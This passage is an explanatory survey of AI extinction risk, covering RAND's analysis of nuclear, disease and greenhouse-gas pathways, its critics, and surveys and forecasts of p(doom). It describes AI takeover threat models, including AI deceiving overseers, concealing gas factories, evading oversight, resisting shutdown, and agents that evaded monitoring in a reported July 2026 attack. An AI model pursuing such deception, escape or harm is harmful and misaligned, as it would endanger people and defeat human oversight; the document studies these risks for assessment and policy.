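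The team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and left aside whether one would try. They also excluded any disaster that left survivors. Few people had studied this narrow question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that people who worry about a sudden loss of control usually focus on preventing or aligning superintelligence and pay less attention to concrete scenarios. Vermeer's team chose three threats that many people already regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

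### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. If an AI fired all of them, each would have to kill about 680,000 people on average to kill all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Vermeer's team concluded that the explosions alone could not reach everyone.

Radioactive fallout would kill many more people, as would nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. But the team found that even warheads aimed at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A disaster smaller than the meteor might still wipe out humans, because we depend on farming. However, even under some of the worst estimates for a full-scale nuclear war, with more than five billion deaths, up to three billion people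 would survive.

The team also considered how an AI might start a nuclear war. A government might give it a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. It might deceive the people who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might break into the weapons' control systems. ABC News reports that the team thought strict safeguards made this impossible "at present", but warned that this could change if governments gave AI a role in these decisions or an AI gained unauthorized access. Their conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on the safeguards, because they expected some people to survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon.

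Other experts take the risk of human extinction from nuclear war more seriously. In October 2026, a commission of dozens of scientists assessed 17 threats to health for the medical journal *The Lancet*. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission gave only two of them "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including AI that helps create biological weapons. The commission considered both unlikely. It may not disagree much with RAND, because Vermeer says only that a nuclear war started by AI would "probably not kill every human being".

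### Disease

The RAND team worried more about disease. Past plagues killed huge numbers of people without ending humanity, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A pandemic would have to kill an extraordinary share of the population to leave fewer than that.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
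| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that is 99.99% lethal, which would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Even a disease that killed all but one person in a million would leave more people than he thinks the species needs to survive.

Where these people lived would matter a great deal. If survival depended on luck or an unusual immune system, a 99.99% death rate would leave about 100 people in a city of a million and two in a town of 20,000. Many of them might never find one another. But if people survived because they lived on a remote island and turned ships away, whole communities would remain, with their farmers, doctors and children. A few thousand people on such an island would be much more likely to recover than the same number scattered across several continents.

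Isolation would also protect people from a disease that no immune system could resist. Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But if one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8.2 million people would survive, even if everyone who caught the disease died. Many communities would cut themselves off during such a pandemic, so the AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way.

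The AI would have to do this while the world around it collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND researchers as saying that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. To kill the survivors, the AI would need capable robots or people who kept working for it. The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

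They also pictured people, rather than an independent AI, carrying out the attack, so the wish to kill everyone could come from a human group, like the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals. In September 2026, according to ABC News, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research aimed at making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and it is very far from a threat to the whole species. The case is evidence that people ask AI for help with dangerous biology, which is only the first part of RAND's scenario.

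### Greenhouse gases

Vermeer's team thought that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, near the poles if necessary. But industry can produce gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team judged that a few hundred million tons of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

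This was the clearest route to extinction the team found. An AI would not need to find isolated communities, since the heat would reach them all. According to The Sociable, the team called it "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of their hypothesis. But they added that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing it, because people could in principle produce the gases without AI.

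The main obstacle is secrecy. A few hundred megatons is less than the weight of plastic that people make every year, but it is an enormous amount to hide. Reaching 300 megatons in ten years would mean producing 30 megatons a year. The AI would have to conceal the factories' purpose, their emissions and the resulting warming until people could no longer stop it.

### Four necessary capabilities

From these three cases, the authors drew up a list of what an AI would need to kill everyone:

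- an aim to cause human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical factories or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

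Deception has the most evidence behind it. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had already seen AI with the capacity to scheme. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but hiding a worldwide chemical industry for ten years would be much harder.

Running without people is probably the most distant of the four. A data center needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, so an AI that outlived humanity would need machines to run mines, factories and power stations. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people only after robots have built an economy that can run without humans. An AI without robots could hire or trick people into starting an attack, as some of RAND's critics suggest, but it could not rely on them to finish an attack meant to kill them too.

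An AI's ability to survive without people may matter less if it uses greenhouse gases. The Sociable lists three minimum requirements for that method, and this ability is not among them. Gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working. But Vermeer argues that full extinction would always require further action after society began to collapse.

Governments could also watch for warning signs of each capability, such as AI with a role in nuclear decisions, AI that runs chemical plants with little supervision, robots that can do most physical work, and AI that deceives its overseers without getting caught. These would show that an obstacle to extinction had weakened, but not that an AI wanted to kill anyone, since most would probably appear for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

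Moon has since co-authored *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which takes a more general approach. It derives three indicators of AI risk from the mathematical models that ecologists use to study populations and ecosystems.

### An AI with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to RAND the month after the report came out. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it argues that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, when people could no longer fight back. Conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 7,800 of the population. At the same rate, an AI could subdue the world by killing about a million people. Once in control, it could cause extinction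 "by any means and over any timespan".

Rotterdam is a poor basis for a worldwide estimate. The bombing followed four days of fighting, and a German army was already in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI would need an equally effective way to enforce its orders. But the Observatory is right that people often submit long before most of them are dead, so taking control could require far less killing than extinction.

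With unlimited time, an AI could also wipe out survivors gradually, as long as it killed them faster than their population grew. Suppose that 820,000 people survive a pandemic and that their population would normally grow by 2% a year. If an AI finds and kills 5% of them every year, the population shrinks by about 3% a year and dies out after roughly 430 years. If the AI finds and kills only 1% a year, the population still grows. An AI with complete control could wipe people out much sooner, because it could prevent them from hiding, storing food or having children.

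One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that it "moves the goalpost". RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques for killing everyone, and the reader did not see why an AI's control over people would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. A commenter answered that anyone who controls a population can order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons for an invented reason. The commenter added that past genocides required little technology, and that an AI that had won permanently might have billions of years to finish the killing.

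This answer works only if the AI has already taken over. RAND's survivor figures are good evidence that some people would survive an AI's attack while humans still run the world. They are weak evidence that people would survive an AI that rules the world, because its subjects couldn't isolate themselves or close its factories. The Observatory's case for the takeover is much weaker. It suggests that an AI might manipulate public opinion, or steal money and hire people, but admits that this is speculative.

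The reply also depends on the AI deciding to kill everyone after it takes over. Having more time makes killing everyone easier, but doesn't give the AI a reason to do it. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, and the chance that the AI then killed everyone were 20%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 2%.

The Observatory's other important objection is that RAND never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. A more intelligent opponent might find something RAND had missed, as Stockfish finds moves that its human opponents do not expect. The same reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should describe at least one strategy that RAND had overlooked. This request is reasonable, but studies of this kind tend to omit technologies that nobody has built yet. Dockrill explains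 that the *Lancet* commission, for example, left out "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life that some scientists fear could threaten humanity, because it was too early to quantify the danger.

### Extinction as a side effect

The RAND study describes extinction as implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The paperclip maximizer does not fit this condition well. Its goal is to make paperclips, and people die because it uses the planet to make them.

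On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares similarly said that he expects very smart systems with "weird alien drives" to rearrange the world to suit those drives. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* compares this with how humans drove many other species to extinction by changing their environment, usually without wanting to. An AI that changed the Earth even more could make it impossible for humans to survive.

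In its model of a sudden loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise requires only an AI competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions under which an autonomous AI could threaten humanity's existence: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Access and persistence resemble items on RAND's list, but the six conditions do not include an aim to cause extinction.

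RAND had a good reason for requiring such an aim. People would notice a spreading disaster and try to stop it, and some would hide from it. An AI is unlikely to overcome this resistance by accident. RAND made the same argument about greenhouse gases. It thought nobody could unintentionally release enough of them to kill everyone, because that would require hiding the work from people.

But the argument assumes that people can still intervene. If an AI ran the world's industry and nobody could overrule it, it could release the gases openly as waste. RAND estimates that a few hundred megatons would be enough, and the reason for releasing them would make no difference. An AI that didn't want anyone dead could still release that much if it cared too little about people to prevent their deaths. The strongest physical evidence in the study therefore also supports the side-effect argument.

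Most side effects of an AI's projects would still leave survivors. People have wiped out many animals that could live in only a few places, but rats, which can live almost anywhere, have thrived alongside us. Humans are at least as adaptable. To kill everyone, the projects would have to make the entire planet uninhabitable, and the AI would also have to leave people without shelters where they could keep cool and grow food.

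### Why survival and recovery need their own analysis

In *Extinction of the human species*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) gives three conditions for extinction. The cause would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which people live, any survivors would have to be unable to support themselves or have children, and humanity would have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. He adds that some possible catastrophes are so large that people could not currently avoid them or defend themselves.

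A catastrophe could therefore cause extinction without killing everyone directly. If the survivors could no longer have children, humanity would die out as they aged. Sienicki and Sienicki count this loss of fertility as a separate event from extinction, because people would still be alive. Showing that extinction must follow would require further assumptions about biology and what the survivors' technology could do.

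The RAND researchers warned that humanity might still be likely to die out after a disaster that left enough people to rebuild, because a small population without a functioning society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. They also thought an attacker might combine several methods. For example, a disease would not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where the survivors lived.

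In theory, a few such disasters would be enough. Three in a row that each killed 99% of the people then alive would reduce 8.2 billion people to 82 million, then 820,000 and finally 8,200. But the second and third might kill a smaller share, because survivors of the first would tend to live in places that are hard to reach, or a larger share, because survivors would have lost hospitals, trade and food supplies. The disasters would affect each other's death tolls, so nobody can work out the result by studying each weapon separately.

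Sienicki and Sienicki separate the prevention of a disaster from recovery after it. They call the difference between what AI systems can do and society's ability to restrain them the capability–control gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the capabilities of AI at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. If AI improves faster than control does, the gap grows. But nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, and a growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the existing safeguards may have plenty of margin. The formula also leaves out recovery. Large food stores and towns that could manage on their own might help a country recover, however well or poorly it controls AI.

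Prevention and recovery are connected, since both may depend on the same governments, power grids and laboratories. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the two were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. But a disaster that defeated a government's safeguards might also destroy the government. If recovery therefore had a 50% chance of failing once prevention had failed, the chance that both failed would be 5%.

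These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the probability of extinction. Engineers who analyze how a machine might fail often score each type of failure by how frequently it happens and how easy it is to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki borrow the idea of tracing failures but assign no such scores. Their method can identify a missing step in a scenario, but it does not show how likely the scenario is.

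### Should developers stop?

In Scientific American, Vermeer says the possibility of extinction is not enough reason to shut down AI development as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's likely benefits. People care a great deal about these benefits, and he thinks they shouldn't give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

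He prefers measures that would help whether or not AI is the cause of the danger. To address the threats he studied, governments could reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for new diseases. He also supports research on AI safety, because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms too.

His argument against a shutdown is less convincing. A person can value the benefits of AI highly and still be willing to wait for them. If AI would have cured diseases in the next ten years, people would die because of a ten-year delay, but most of the benefits would still arrive, whereas extinction would end them permanently. A government could also continue development and stop only at a chosen point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of halting when models approach dangerous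 levels of automated AI research, long before anyone would have to defend against a hostile superintelligence.

To choose between these policies, governments would need to know how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce the danger. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance to 410 million. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such predictions were useful for policy and did not make one. The team also did not study whether an AI would try to kill everyone, so its findings can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

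## Surveys and forecasts of extinction risk

The RAND team declined to estimate how likely extinction is, but others have tried by surveying AI researchers, having forecasters debate for months, polling the public and, in November 2026, questioning AI models. The answers range from zero to near certainty, partly because the questions cover different outcomes and have different deadlines, or none.

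### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. It asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit.

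*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% among the 1,321 researchers who got this question. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines turned the survey's result into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered humanity's permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who expected everyone to survive under AI rule could have answered 50%.

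AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that the survey used four versions of the question. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%. The higher figure was for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than the same outcomes from any AI-related cause. But as in Istanbul, different people answered the general question and the one about control, so the difference doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. People also tend to choose round numbers, so if the middle of a group falls between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, a few answers can double the median.

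Only about one in seven invitees took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined because he thought many questions were written from the doomers' perspective. If other skeptics did the same, the survey overstated researchers' concern. Critics also note that AI Impacts has received money from groups that worry about extinction. Grace, who led the survey, responds that she has written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

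### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, wanted to know what would happen if people had time to argue instead of giving the quick answers that surveys record. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity made forecasts alone and in teams, explained their reasons, and tried to change one another's minds.

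In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. After four months of debate, the two groups' estimates were still about as far apart as before.

The Institute's smaller follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), examined why people disagree about the risk. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other.

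The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether a testing organization such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point on average.

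Arithmetic helps explain why. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12% and gives AI a 10% chance of passing such a test. A pass can raise the estimate to 1.2% at most, because a 10% chance of holding that estimate already accounts for the full 0.12%. An event could raise the estimate to 20% only if the skeptic now gives it a chance of 0.6% or less. Skeptics who already expect AI to become very capable therefore have no reason to raise their estimates sharply when it does.

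OpenAI's agents met only part of this test in July 2026, because they did not copy themselves beyond the company's reach.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many skeptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong but doubted that it would do so this century or that it would kill everyone.

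### What public figures disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

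The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When Koçak and colleagues paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The same was true of 37% of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 26% of pairs about its effect on relationships.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about the danger from future AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually. He thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would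 require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

They disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures, and evidence could in principle help answer both questions. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast. Disputes about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causes, while those about relationships with AI depended more on values and definitions.

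The study covers only what guests said in public, to one host, and it does not assess whether their premises are true. In 76% of cases, the argument for a conclusion also depended on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to infer. But the result fits the Institute's experience that people who share values and facts can still make forecasts that differ a hundredfold.

### Newer forecasts

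In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which should make it easier to tell whether experts have changed their minds or different experts have answered, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains.

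Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report, gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

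| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for a catastrophe, and LEAP did not ask for a corresponding forecast of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. If the same four-to-one ratio applied here, the 10% for rapid progress would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction.

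Each column assumes one scenario, so an overall forecast depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. Someone who gave rapid progress an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. The latest *AI 2027* timelines would make the rapid column more relevant, at least for mental work.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The superforecasters, whose 2022 estimates of extinction risk were low, therefore do expect AI to cause serious accidents, but they doubt that these will escalate to extinction.

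Even a careful panel's forecasts can mislead if readers misunderstand the question. LEAP once asked its members to predict which scenario their fellow panelists would later say had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. The Institute corrected the report after titotal and others objected, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

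Several recent surveys of specialists ask about worry or policy instead of probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher could believe that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) therefore has a misleading title, but it makes the fair point that asking respondents for the probability of extinction will draw more attention to extinction than an open question does.

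Intelligibberish also cites an earlier survey of AI experts in which only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central idea of the paperclip argument. The experts who knew most about AI safety were the most worried. Reading the arguments may have made them worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them.

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of specialists in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most had chosen their careers because they believed the danger was large.

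*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the American national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept for the sake of global leadership in AI. Neither view implies a particular p(doom), since a person might hold either one with an estimate of 1% or 50%.

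### What the public says

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a similar majority in a September 2026 poll, taken after Coxon's resignation.

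By contrast, the median member of LEAP's public sample saw only a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Human extinction caused by AI would count as such a disaster, so a consistent respondent can't give it a higher probability over the same period. Both results can be accurate, because the YouGov question had no such deadline and some people may call a 20% chance "somewhat likely". But the YouGov poll is much better evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI than that most of them expect to die because of it.

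### Asking the machines

On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, word for word. Each model had to give a probability, a range, a short explanation and the most likely cause. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the answers.

The median estimate across 241 models was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, ahead of competition between developers, accidents within organizations and deliberate misuse.

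Like the researchers' 5%, the 10% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. It measures what these models tend to write when asked this question. Language models learn from human writing, which includes the AI Impacts survey, news reports about it, and the public guesses of well-known people. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, surveys or forecasters. Developers also train the models to give answers they consider reasonable, which may push the numbers closer together.

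The models were trained on much of the same text, and some share a developer, so their 241 answers are not independent judgments and their agreement adds little to the evidence. Kauk makes the same point and warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

Copying less easily explains why the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models might be better at assessing the danger, or they might have retained more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests that developers could test this by training models without the published estimates and checking whether the answers stay the same.

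### Public p(doom) figures

A p(doom) is one person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025) collected the following figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

| Person | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | over 80% |
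| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% |

The list is not a true ranking, because the people on it were not all answering the same question. Many gave no deadline, and some counted outcomes in which everyone survives. Christiano's 46% was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and he also gave a 20% chance that most people would die in that period. A journalist could quote either number as his p(doom).

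Some more recent figures are clearer. Hubinger's "above 10%" was the chance of all humans dying within a decade. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Carlsmith's estimate is still unusual because it includes the steps used to reach it.

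Combining forecasts does not remove these problems. The EA Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that some combined forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten. In one case, the forecasts gave a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that included it.

### The case against the numbers

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or when. One respondent might have imagined an engineered disease and another a slow loss of political power. Their estimates would then refer to different scenarios, and nobody could check the reasoning behind either.

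Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey does provide that information, since half of respondents put the risk at 5% or more. But van Erven is right that it is not evidence for any particular step in a doomsday scenario. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and would rather fund research that assesses each risk separately.

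Hinton, whose own estimate is among the most widely quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios. "They're just giving you their gut feeling," he said.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the paths of known asteroids. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and no tested theory describes it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base costly restrictions on it.

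They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the disasters will happen is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. So even if none happened, it would be unclear which forecaster was better, and for human extinction there are no outcomes to check forecasts against.

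Defenders of the estimates reply that anyone deciding whether to act on the risk has to judge its size, even without giving a number. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters thought, the measure would save about 3.1 million lives on average, at about $3,200 each. If the risk is one in a million, it would save about 820 lives on average, at about $12 million each. A government that rejects the measure because the risk is unknown is in practice treating the risk as very small.

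In this example, the measure is well worth its cost whether the risk is 0.38%, as superforecasters estimate, or 3%, as experts do, so their long dispute doesn't affect the decision. The dispute would matter a great deal for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would cost far more.

The reply is correct about decisions, but it doesn't make any of the estimates more reliable. The claim that a measure would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess. With billions of lives in the calculation, even a wild guess can seem to justify enormous spending. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so both sides could support cheap precautions while still disagreeing about drastic ones.

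### The forecasters' record

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but many of the people who make them have also predicted AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of those progress forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

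Todd, an AI writer on the LEAP panel, included his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, whose median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.

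Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021, they predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition math problems by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Grey and Segerie recount. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to a group of AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This comparison somewhat favors the experts because it includes only advances that occurred. A person who called everything certain would have gotten a perfect score.

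The forecasting record is a strong reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a doomsday scenario on the grounds that AI will not be capable enough for decades. It is less relevant to the scenario's other steps. A forecaster who underestimated AI's math scores may still be right about whether AI will seek power, whether people will stop it, and whether anyone will survive.

Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by giving dangerous AI a 40% chance of existing by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. If such AI is now certain to arrive, the estimate rises to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' 3%. The LEAP panel's answers imply a larger change, from 2% to 10% for a catastrophe by 2100, but even at 10%, most worlds with rapid progress would avoid one.

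Forecasters have also been more accurate about AI's effects on society than about its abilities. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Extinction would require AI to have both great ability and an enormous effect on the world. But the forecasters' record on economic effects offers limited reassurance, because an AI attack might happen much faster than economic change, which can take years.

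### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by international experts led by Bengio, concluded that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, according to Axios, AI would need to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

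The report came out in February. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached real systems and evaded oversight for days, so two of the obstacles on Axios' list are weaker than they seemed. AI can also work alone for much longer than it could in February. But OpenAI could still switch the July agents off.

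## The science fiction objection and earlier far-fetched dangers

Many people dismiss the whole subject as science fiction and never argue about the size of the risk. They may mean that the idea came from novels and films, that its supporters skip steps in their argument, that nobody could ever prove it wrong, that AI companies profit from it, or that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. These are separate claims, and some are much stronger than others.

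### An idea that began in fiction

The fear that machines will replace people is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving quickly and would one day rule over people. He proposed destroying every machine. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and kill every human except one.

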